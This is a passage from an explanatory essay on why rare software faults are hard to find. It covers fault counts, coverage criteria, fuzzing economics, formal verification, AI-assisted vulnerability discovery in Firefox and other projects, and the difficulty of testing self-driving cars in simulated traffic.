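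The counts also come only from failures that somebody noticed and explained. Of 342 medical recalls, 109 came with enough information to work out the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions is likely to be rare and hard to reproduce, so it may never be explained. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn did this work, extends the finding to thousands of failure reports, but more reports of the same kind do not remove the bias. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six values and warns that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

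A failure that depends on only a few conditions can still be very rare in use. If each of six conditions holds for one input in ten, independently of the others, all six hold for one input in a million. Even a failure that depends on one condition can escape testing. Ariane 5's software failed because the rocket flew faster horizontally than Ariane 4 had, and a single zero in a database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown.

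### Code behind many branches

In an example from NASA (2012), a program fails only when an altitude setting is zero and a flow rate is below 2.2 liters per minute, because the faulty line is inside a check on the flow rate, which is inside a check on the altitude. Larger programs can have many more nested checks.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, model this effect by treating a program as a tree that splits in two at every check. They assign each branch a random probability between 0 and 1, so the chance of reaching a given piece of code is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to it. In this model, half of the code ten branches deep runs less than about once in 16,000 executions, and half of the code twenty branches deep runs less than about once in 350 million.

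The rates also spread further apart with depth. Bishop and Bloomfield measure the spread by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate, and find that it grows roughly as 0.84√*B*, where *B* is the number of branches. They checked the model on a European Space Agency program of about 10,000 lines with known faults. The 28 faults they measured lay in code that ran about as often as the rest, and σ was about 2.2. Earlier research found values between 2.6 and 3.5 for operating systems, which are probably at least a hundred times larger. The middle two thirds of faults have failure rates within a factor of about 80 of one another when σ is 2.2, and within a factor of about 1,100 when it is 3.5.

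This is fairly direct but limited evidence that complexity itself hides faults. The comparison covers only one small program and a few operating systems whose exact sizes Bishop and Bloomfield did not know. The space agency's program was also less like a tree than the model assumes, because much of its code lay along a central path that ran every time, with side branches that soon rejoined it.

### Sequences and timing

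Suppose another version of the cut-in program stops tracking a neighboring car once a truck has hidden it from the sensors for more than three seconds, and then takes two seconds to detect it again when it reappears. This program fails only after a particular sequence of events. A test that starts one second before the cut-in, with every car in view, cannot reveal the fault, whatever gap or speed it uses.

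Longer tests have many more possible histories. If the other car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and chooses once a second, there are 59,049 different ten-second encounters. Doubling the length squares that number, to about 3.5 billion. A tester doesn't need to run them all, because many histories leave the program in the same state. If a program uses only the last three seconds of sensor data, for example, the tester doesn't need to vary anything older. But in a complicated program it can be hard to know which past events still affect its behavior.

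Butler and Finelli's life-testing calculation assumed a constant failure probability, but they note that a design flaw can corrupt a program's internal state and make later outputs wrong. If the failure probability changes during a flight, the tester has to estimate it separately for each stage, each time starting the program in a state typical of that stage. This takes even more testing than the million years they calculated for a constant probability.

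Sequences also make the limit of six conditions less reassuring. A tester can describe the other car's behavior as one condition, "brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds", or as 30, by setting the car's acceleration separately for each tenth of a second. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective for real-time software and other programs that depend on the order of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complicated series of events left an urgent task waiting for a less urgent one and locked up critical processes.

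### The easy faults go first

Early in testing, developers usually find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, measured how quickly the remaining faults become rare. According to Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018), they had experienced developers independently write programs to the same specification. They ran each program until it failed, fixed the fault and ran it again. Then they went back to the unrepaired program and repeated the process, 50 times in all, to estimate how often each fault caused a failure.

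Butler and Finelli reproduce the results for one program, called A1:

| Faults fixed | Failure probability per input | Average wait for the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 input |
| 2 | 0.11 | 9 inputs |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 384 inputs |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 475 inputs |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 850 inputs |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 1,306 inputs |

Nagel and Skrivan found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line as they fixed more faults. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking software, found roughly the same pattern. On the line that Butler and Finelli fitted for A1, the failure probability falls by a factor of about four with each fix. They extended the line to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, the level required of a flight-control program, and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs.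 At ten inputs a second, a tester would wait about 340,000 years to see that failure.

The fitted line is probably too optimistic about A1. Most of the fall in failure probability in the table comes between the first and third fixes. From the third to the sixth, each fix divides the probability by only about 1.5, and at that rate A1 would need about 65 more fixes to reach the target. Finding the last fault would still take hundreds of thousands of years, because that time depends mainly on how low the target is. Butler and Finelli's results for the other five programs range from 9 fixes and 45,000 years to 58 fixes and 680,000 years. Even if A1 received just one input a minute and testers ran it a thousand times faster than that, finding the last fault would take about 42 years.

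Test data from a real command and control system show the same slowdown (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The figures on 5,000-year faults given earlier come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, which shows that many rare faults can remain in products people use every day. The study covers faults that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) puts the share of 5,000-year faults above 60 percent instead of about a third, perhaps because it also counts somewhat more frequent ones. IBM learned of such faults because it had many customers.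 If 5,000 installations are running, a 5,000-year fault causes a failure somewhere about once a year.

Ladkin infers that statistical testing can find only the faults behind at most two thirds of failures, but this treats the share of faults as if it were the share of failures. In Adams's data, the most troublesome faults each caused a failure about every 19 months, and the rarest third each caused one about every 5,000 years. If the most troublesome faults made up one percent of all faults, they caused roughly a hundred times as many failures as the rarest third. An office could ignore the rarest third, but in flight control, where the target is one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, even one of those faults would cause failures more than 200 times too often.

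### Learned components

A tester who can read the cut-in program's faulty rule knows to try a car whose center is just short of the lane line and another whose center is just past it. If a neural network decides which cars matter, the tester has no such rule to read. Developers trained the network on examples, and its behavior depends on millions of numerical weights, none of which stands for "center across the line".

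This undermines the methods above in two ways. Testers can't reliably divide inputs into classes that the program treats alike, because they don't know where the network's boundaries between classes lie. Rarely executed code also no longer helps them locate faults, since a typical image-recognition network does the same multiplications and additions for every picture. A test on one picture can run every line of the code and still provide almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next.

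The network also lacks a complete specification of what it should do. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so developers rely on labeled pictures. If a kind of pedestrian is missing from those pictures, it may also be missing from the tests. A tester can still recognize a failure of the whole car, such as an avoidable collision, without knowing what the network should have computed.

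He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that the millions of parameters in such models add to a system's complexity and uncertainty. The number of scenarios to consider already grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings. They know of no automated vehicle that has been proved crash-free in real traffic, and propose proving instead that a vehicle's failure rate is below a chosen limit. A network's parameters do not change during a drive, though, so a larger network does not by itself mean more situations to test. It may even make fewer mistakes than a small one, which would make its remaining failures harder to find.

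### Complexity or maturity?

A1's failures became rare because its developers fixed the common ones, while its code hardly became more complicated. A simple program that has been in use for years may also have only rare failures left, so the fact that today's complicated programs seldom fail is not enough to show that complexity hides failures. A fair comparison would be between a simple and a complicated program after the same amount of testing.

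Bishop and Bloomfield give a formula that separates the two influences. A fault that causes λ failures an hour survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−λ*t*), so on average it still adds λe^(−λ*t*) to the failure rate afterwards. That contribution is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*). A program that began with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate after testing of at most

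*N* / (e*t*)

The formula assumes that developers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure, without adding new ones, and that people keep using the program in the same way.

Larger programs tend to have more faults, roughly in proportion to their length. After 10,000 hours of testing, a program that began with ten faults will, at worst, fail about once in 2,700 hours on average, while one that began with 100 faults may fail once in 270 hours. The next failure may then be easier to find in the more complicated program, but its testers need ten times as many hours to guarantee the same failure rate. Wachi's claim is therefore stronger for finding all or nearly all the failures than for finding one more.

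Complicated programs don't always reach that worst case. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound falls by a factor of two to three if the faults' failure rates are as widely spread as those of the operating systems, because many of the faults then cause failures too rarely to matter much. Littlewood reports that the time between Windows failures rose from about 300 hours to about 3,000 while Windows grew larger and more complex. He estimates that Windows XP had more than a million faults. These figures fit the idea that large programs have many faults that are each very hard to find, but Microsoft also had years of testing and customer reports to learn from, so maturity could explain much of the improvement.

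Kuhn and colleagues found little evidence that failures take more conditions to trigger as software matures. Failures in the NASA system, which was still in development, needed more conditions than failures in medical devices already on the market. But the medical devices ran small or medium-sized programs and the NASA system was large and distributed, so size may explain the difference.

Researchers have tried for decades to predict faults from the size or complexity of code. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of several hundred modules in two releases of a commercial system. Longer modules had somewhat more faults found before release, but length did not predict the number found afterwards. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure based on the number of decisions in the code, was no better than length at predicting which modules were prone to faults and failures.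 Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that had hardly any trouble in use.

One explanation is that developers had tested those modules thoroughly, but Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort. A low fault count before release may mean that a module is good or that nobody tested it closely, so without that data the count is weak evidence of whether complexity hides faults.

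More recent research has far more data, but it still cannot count the faults that everyone has missed. The PROMISE repository, described in *Retrospective* (2025), gathered hundreds of data sets on defect prediction and other topics. Its defect data record faults that somebody found, and so does a recent Shape of Code analysis of how many faults developers fixed per line in each file. Such data can help a team decide where to look next. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting reliability from software structure, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

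How people use a program can affect its failure rate as much as its structure does. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reran a test of missile-tracking programs that AI coding agents had written to a single specification. The original test scattered simulated radar points evenly over a square. When the new test bunched the points together, three of the unchanged programs failed up to 3.9 times as often, while a fourth, written in Python, failed less often. A comparison of simple and complicated programs would therefore have to control for the inputs as well as the amount of testing.

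Researchers could compare simple and complicated programs more directly by planting similar faults in both, testing each for the same time on realistic inputs, and counting the faults that testing missed. They would know how many faults there were to find, which they can't learn from bug reports. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and the mistakes that developers find hardest to imagine would be the hardest to plant.

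## Finding faults in the code itself

Developers who have a program's source code can search it for faults directly, without waiting for a car or an aircraft to malfunction. They can start by recording which parts of the code their tests run, since a test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs.

### Coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, requires the tests to make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

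*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how aviation uses these measures. DO-178B, the main document that American regulators used to approve airborne software, assigned each program a level based on a safety assessment of the aircraft. Levels A to C required full statement coverage, levels A and B also required full decision coverage, and only level A, the most critical, required MC/DC. Its replacement, DO-178C, kept these requirements.

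Suppose a driving program should brake when the gap ahead is too short (A) and the neighboring car has either crossed the lane line (B) or switched on its turn signal (C). In logical form, the rule is A and (B or C). Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Gap too short (A) | Across the line (B) | Signaling (C) | Should brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
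| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Test 1 alone achieves full statement coverage because it runs the braking code. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage, but a program that checked only the gap would pass both. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

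A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the decisions in level A software from five aircraft systems. About four fifths had a single condition, but two had at least 36. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while 37 tests would take less than half a second.

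The smaller set of tests can miss a fault. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets, so the rule becomes (A and B) or C. The car now brakes for any neighbor that signals, however far away, yet the program passes all four tests, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. If test 2 had used a distant car that was signaling but had not crossed the line, the four tests would still have achieved MC/DC and would have exposed the fault.

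Coverage also can't reveal missing code. The braking rule above has no code for a car that has begun to drift across without signaling, so full coverage doesn't require a test of that case. Aviation developers therefore write tests from the requirements and use coverage only to check how thorough those tests were. If some code never runs during the tests, the tests or the requirements may have a gap, or the program may do something that nobody asked for. Coverage of the source code can also overstate how much of the program the tests ran. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement may cover 75 percent or less of the instructions the compiler produces.

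Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey showing that many aviation developers consider MC/DC difficult and exorbitantly expensive. NASA advises its engineers to rewrite requirements, where possible, so that no requirement combines several conditions.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to detect faults. They took five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, and drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' own. They then used a tool to plant faults by making small changes to the code, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many each set detected.

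Across test sets of all sizes, coverage and fault detection rose together, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.95. But larger sets cover more code and detect more faults. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It fell to almost zero for Joda Time, a date-handling library, and ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection hardly any better than statement coverage did.

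Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality, but their data are weak evidence for this. Their test sets rarely reached very high coverage, while level A software must reach 100 percent, and some earlier studies had found a relationship between coverage and effectiveness only at high coverage. They also excluded every planted fault that the developers' full set of tests missed, up to 35 percent of the total in one program, and so left out the faults that were hardest to detect. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a group that included Holmes, later argued that experimenters should not hold the number of tests fixed in such comparisons. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so a comparison at equal size leaves out much of the benefit. Developers still have good reason to write more tests when coverage is low,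 but high coverage alone doesn't justify stopping.

### Fuzzing

Coverage can also guide a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on randomly generated inputs, often more than a thousand a second, and watches for crashes. The most popular fuzzers are gray-box tools that start with a few valid inputs. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit or copying a block, and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it to change again later. Otherwise it discards the input.

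Suppose a program crashes only when a three-byte input spells BUG, and it checks the letters one at a time. A fuzzer that picks all three bytes at random needs about 16.8 million tries on average. A gray-box fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new branch, so once it finds one that begins with B, it can modify that input to find the U. If it changes one random byte at a time and always works from its latest success, each letter takes about 768 tries on average (three positions times 256 values), or about 2,300 for all three. Keeping these partial successes makes it much easier to reach code behind many nested checks, which random inputs almost never run.

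This works only if the program checks one letter at a time. If it compares all three letters in a single step, a partly correct guess doesn't reach a new branch. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes white-box fuzzing, which can pass such a check by analyzing the code and using a solver to calculate an input that satisfies the condition.

A fuzzer also needs some sign that the program has failed. Developers can insert checks, called sanitizers, that stop the program when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside the memory reserved for it. But the faulty cut-in program from earlier runs normally except that it brakes too late, so a fuzzer would miss the fault unless developers added a check on the distance between the cars.

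Böhme (2023) describes fuzzing as surprisingly efficient but exponentially costly. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 faults in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects. To learn what more machines would achieve, they ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They rescaled the results so that eight hours of fuzzing on one machine counted as one hour on eight. This assumes the machines share their discoveries instantly, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

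With more machines, the fuzzer found the same faults much faster. By this calculation, 512 machines would crash as many programs in under a minute as one machine did in almost six hours. Finding additional faults took many more machines, because each doubling added only about the same number of new ones. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines find nothing for a month, so the company switches to 2.5 million and finds five critical faults. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker using the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

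A simple model explains the cost. If a random input triggers fault *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of faults found after *n* inputs is

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Testing is likely to reveal a fault once *n* reaches about 1/*pᵢ*. If each remaining fault is ten times rarer than the last, finding each one takes about ten times as many inputs as finding the one before. According to the line Butler and Finelli fitted to program A1, each new fault would take about four times as many inputs to find as the previous one.

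The model describes a fuzzer that ignores feedback, and real fuzzers do not always behave as it predicts. When Böhme and Falk ran one for three months on libxml2, a library that reads XML files, it began making discoveries faster partway through, perhaps because it had reached a new part of the code. Three of the six programs in that group needed more than exponential growth in the number of machines to keep producing new test inputs at a steady rate.

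Ecologists use the same formula to predict how many species they will see as they catch more animals. In earlier work on fuzzing, Böhme borrowed their methods, treating each input as an animal and, for instance, each distinct path through the program as a species. Suppose a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs, and 40 paths have come up exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about 40 in 10 million, or 1 in 250,000, because any input was equally likely to have come last, and 40 of them would have found a new path if they had. If another ten paths have come up exactly twice, a related formula gives an estimate of at least 40² ÷ (2 × 10) = 80 undiscovered paths.

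These estimates help a developer decide when to stop. At 1,000 inputs a second, a 1 in 250,000 chance that the next input takes a new path means finding one about every four minutes, so it makes sense to continue. At 1 in 10 billion, the wait would be almost four months. If every undiscovered failure lies on a new path, the chance that the next input causes such a failure is at most the chance that it takes a new path.

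That condition often fails in driving software. The faulty cut-in program may run the same lines at a gap of 20 meters, where it crashes, as at 29 meters, where it doesn't. The estimate also applies to the fuzzer's mix of inputs rather than the operational profile, and a gray-box fuzzer changes that mix as it runs. The estimate is therefore useful for managing a search, but it doesn't measure how often the software would fail on the road.

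### Proof

Model checking and theorem proving can cover every input at once. In model checking, developers write a simplified description of the system as a set of states, and a program explores every state that the system can reach. For example, one version of the cut-in program loses track of a car after a truck has hidden it for three seconds. A small model could record whether the program is tracking the car, how long the truck has hidden the car, how long ago the car reappeared, and which of three positions the car is in. With time in tenths of a second, this model has about 3,900 states.

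The checker begins with the starting state, lists every state that could follow, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a forbidden state, such as an untracked car moving into the lane ahead, it prints the sequence of events that led there. Developers can then try that sequence on the real program as a candidate failure case. If the checker finds no forbidden state, the model cannot fail, however long it runs. The checker examines each state once instead of running billions of different 20-second encounters. But with six neighboring cars instead of one, the model has about 3.6 × 10²¹ combinations of states. The result also applies only to the model, which may differ from the real program.

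In theorem proving, someone writes a mathematical argument and a computer checks each step. In the running example, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs a gap of *v*/2 + *v*²/14 meters when it closes at *v* meters per second on a car moving at constant speed. One theorem can establish this for every closing speed, while tests could try only some.

The best-known large example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart and controls their access to memory. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its developers proved that the C code always follows a formal specification, and later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. According to seL4's website, the proof rules out classes of common errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some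 data.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the guarantee. The hardware must work as specified, and the handwritten assembly code must be correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The developers no longer have to trust the compiler, because a tool verifies its output at moderate optimization levels. They review the remaining low-level parts by hand, and those parts could still contain faults.

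The original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 2,000 person-years, and the true figure would probably be higher because the parts of a large program interact. AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, so labor may soon matter less. A developer does not have to trust the AI, because the computer checks every step, but people still have to decide which theorem to prove.

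Large learned controllers are harder to verify. In a common kind of neural network, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero. If 300 units could do either, depending on the input, within the range being checked, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Proof tools can rule out most of them in groups, but driving networks may have millions of units. Without a complete specification of what the network should do, developers can try to prove that small changes to an image never change the network's answer. However, a network that always classifies a certain pedestrian as background would pass this check.

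A developer can instead put a short conventional program between the network and the brakes, and prove that the program applies the brakes whenever the measured gap falls to the minimum in the formula above. This protects against a bad decision by the network, but not against a bad measurement. If a second network measures the gap and misses the car ahead, the car can crash even though the proof is correct.

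A proof against the wrong specification has a similar weakness. Suppose the cut-in program's specification requires it to respond once the neighboring car's center crosses the line. A developer could prove that the program always obeys this rule, and the car would still crash at gaps between 12 and 27 meters. If the specification instead required the car never to hit a vehicle it could have avoided by braking promptly, the proof attempt would fail and lead the developer to the fault. The first proof still has some value because it shows that the program always follows its rule, so testers can concentrate on whether the rule is right.

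### AI systems that read code

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that skilled security researchers find faults that fuzzers miss, largely by reading the code and reasoning about it. In 2026 AI models began to do this well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed between 17 and 31 security faults a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to figures reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison.

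Until then, AI-generated bug reports had mostly been a nuisance to open-source developers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that anyone could produce a plausible report with little effort, but a developer needed much longer to check it. The reports then improved quickly. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could use), which Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release.

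Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the error, so the line would have counted as tested under statement coverage.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 faults in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

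Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. The firms prioritized the most serious candidates, so the rate may differ for the rest.

Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about 12 percent. In May the figures were 97 patches for 1,596 reports (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and finding a vulnerability doesn't make the software more reliable until it is patched.

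In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since published details of some patched faults, which outsiders can check, but these details don't settle how the models compare.

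In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the comparison in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a clear jump in the ability to exploit known faults, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how large the practical gain was in finding faults. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 major organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults with that much spending.

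Epoch AI's best evidence for this doubt comes from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that several AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding faults was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which faults were serious. That can matter a great deal in practice, because people have to check every report.

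These results weaken Wachi's claim that failures are hard to find in complicated software, at least for faults that show up in the code. Firefox is one of the most complicated programs in everyday use, and hundreds of its faults became easy to find within a few months, though the browser was no simpler than before. How hard a fault is to find therefore depends on the search method. In the formula for fuzzing, a fault's *pᵢ* may be tiny when a fuzzer guesses inputs and large when a model reads the code.

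But the formula applies to the new method too. Once a model has found the faults it finds easily, the rest are those it usually misses. The result for curl fits this pattern, but curl may also have few faults left. Having two different models search the same version of a program separately could help to show which explanation is right. If one found 200 faults, the other found 150, and 120 were the same, ecologists' methods would give an estimated total of 200 × 150 ÷ 120 = 250 faults, including 20 that neither model had found. The true number would probably be higher, because both models would tend to find the same easy faults.

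Mozilla is more optimistic. It writes that "the defects are finite" and that developers can at last find them all, because it has seen no kind of fault that people can find but the model can't. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), however, argues from the theory of computing that the supply of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. Using earlier data, Rescorla could not rule out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for years.

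Any one version of Firefox must have a finite number of faults, but each new version adds code. To show that the faults are running out, Mozilla would have to search with the same effort every month and find fewer each time. The jump to 423 fixes shows only that the search improved. Mozilla warns that as AI writes more software, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their faults may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

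Driving software has benefited less from these advances than browsers have. The AI tools have mostly found security faults, many of which show up when the program misuses memory. An AI tool might detect that the cut-in program's written rule makes it brake too late, if the tool could also model how traffic behaves. A learned controller has no such rule to read, so developers still have to find most of its failures by running it.

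## Why other road users make useful failures rarer

A developer who tests a driving program by running it has to decide what the other road users do. Suppose another car picks one of five actions each second: hold its speed, accelerate, brake, move left or move right. Over ten seconds it can behave in 5¹⁰ ways, or about 10 million. Each additional car multiplies the number of scenarios by about 10 million, so three cars give 5³⁰, or about 10²¹. A computer that simulated a million scenarios a second would take about ten seconds to finish the one-car scenarios and about 30 million years to finish the three-car scenarios.

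Testers can skip most of these scenarios, because many are nearly identical and in many others the cars never come close. They could also vary one car at a time, which takes only about 30 million scenarios for three cars, but this may miss failures that involve more than one other car. For example, a program that brakes correctly when a car cuts in may still get into trouble if another driver is following too closely.

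### Traffic that reacts

A tester can avoid inventing other drivers' behavior by recording real traffic and replaying it around the tested car. However, the recorded drivers were responding to the original car. If the tested car slows down a little earlier than the original did, the replayed car behind it keeps following its recorded path and hits it.

*AETHER* (2026) describes an experiment with four planners in recorded scenes. When the other vehicles simply replayed their recorded movements, between 39 and 47 percent of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed vehicle drove into a tested car that had left its recorded path. In 656 matched runs, letting the other vehicles react reduced the collisions that weren't the planner's fault from 195 to 9. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance. Developers investigating the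 replay collisions in those runs would therefore have been looking for a planner fault that didn't exist in nearly two thirds of cases.

When testers use reactive traffic, the results depend heavily on how they set the simulated drivers to react. In a set of busy encounters in *Apollo World* (2026), the tested car collided 2.1 percent of the time with the most conservative drivers, 3.8 percent with the default settings and 15.6 percent with the most aggressive drivers. Simple rule-based drivers can make a planner look too good, according to a 2025 finding by Hagedorn and colleagues cited in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). Copying recorded traffic more closely doesn't always help. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that the most realistic simulated drivers were not always the best at reacting to a car that departed from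 the recording.

A bad decision may also affect traffic some distance from the car that made it. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues give the example of a slightly aggressive merge that causes no collision but sets off a chain of braking among the cars behind. A test that checks only the merging car would count this as a pass.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that validating a simulator of human drivers is as hard as validating the driving program. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts one program's accident rate. The developer then releases a new version that, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something strange that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old version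 never caused it. This is a serious objection when developers use a simulator to certify a very low accident rate. It matters less when they use it to look for faults, since they can examine each failure and judge whether real drivers would behave that way.

### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes how dangerous events are so rare, among so many variables, that most available data contains very little information about them.

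A failure becomes rarer as it depends on more road users' actions, especially when each of those actions is unlikely. Suppose that, in the five-action example, a failure occurs only if one car takes a particular action in two particular seconds. One random scenario in 25 meets that condition. If three cars must each do so, only one in 15,625 does. In real traffic the probability is usually lower, because drivers choose dangerous actions much less than a fifth of the time. But it is higher than multiplying the individual probabilities would suggest, because one driver's hard braking often makes the next driver brake hard too.

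Engineers can often handle rare failures or many variables when they face only one of the two. For example, He and colleagues cite offshore platforms, where failures are rare but the system is simple enough to analyze mathematically, and the game of Go, which has a vast number of positions. A Go program can learn from every game because every game has a result, whereas almost every drive ends safely. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of their article, Liu and Feng explain that the usual methods for estimating rare events can become much less efficient as variables are added. Deep learning handles many variables well but needs examples of the events that matter.

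They also prove a theorem about training. Developers train a neural network by calculating, for each example, how a change in the network's weights would affect its performance, and then averaging the results. Suppose the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that only a fraction ρ of the examples, the dangerous ones, affect the expected result. A developer could average every contribution, or count the ordinary ones as zero. Both methods give the right answer on average, but their random errors differ:

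Var(all contributions) ≥ (1/ρ) × Var(dangerous contributions only)

If one example in a million is dangerous, averaging over all the examples makes the variance at least a million times larger than averaging over only the dangerous ones. The theorem also applies when a tester trains a network to drive the other cars dangerously, because most moments in traffic give that network nothing to learn from.

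The proof assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones, which Liu and Feng consider approximately true early in training. If ordinary examples contributed exactly nothing, ignoring them would make no difference. Someone still has to collect or generate dangerous examples, because ignoring ordinary ones doesn't produce more of them. When developers train a driving program, near misses count as dangerous examples because they show which responses avoided a crash. As the program improves, it has fewer crashes and near misses to learn from.

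### When a collision is informative

In a simulator, a tester can make collisions common by making the other drivers dangerous. A simulated driver whose only goal is to cause a crash, such as the pure attacker in Wachi's experiment, can ram the tested car. The developer learns little from such a crash, because perhaps no program could have avoided it. A useful failure has to be physically possible, plausible in traffic, avoidable by a competent driver and informative about what to fix.

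As in the earlier cut-in example, only a limited range of gaps can expose a faulty program. Suppose the tested car is now driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the intruder at 12 m/s. A good driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs, by the same arithmetic, a gap of about 11.3 meters, with 6 meters to react and 5.3 to brake.

If a program reacts later than the good driver, the useful band is as wide as the closing speed multiplied by the extra delay, so it shrinks as the program improves. The unavoidable crashes remain:

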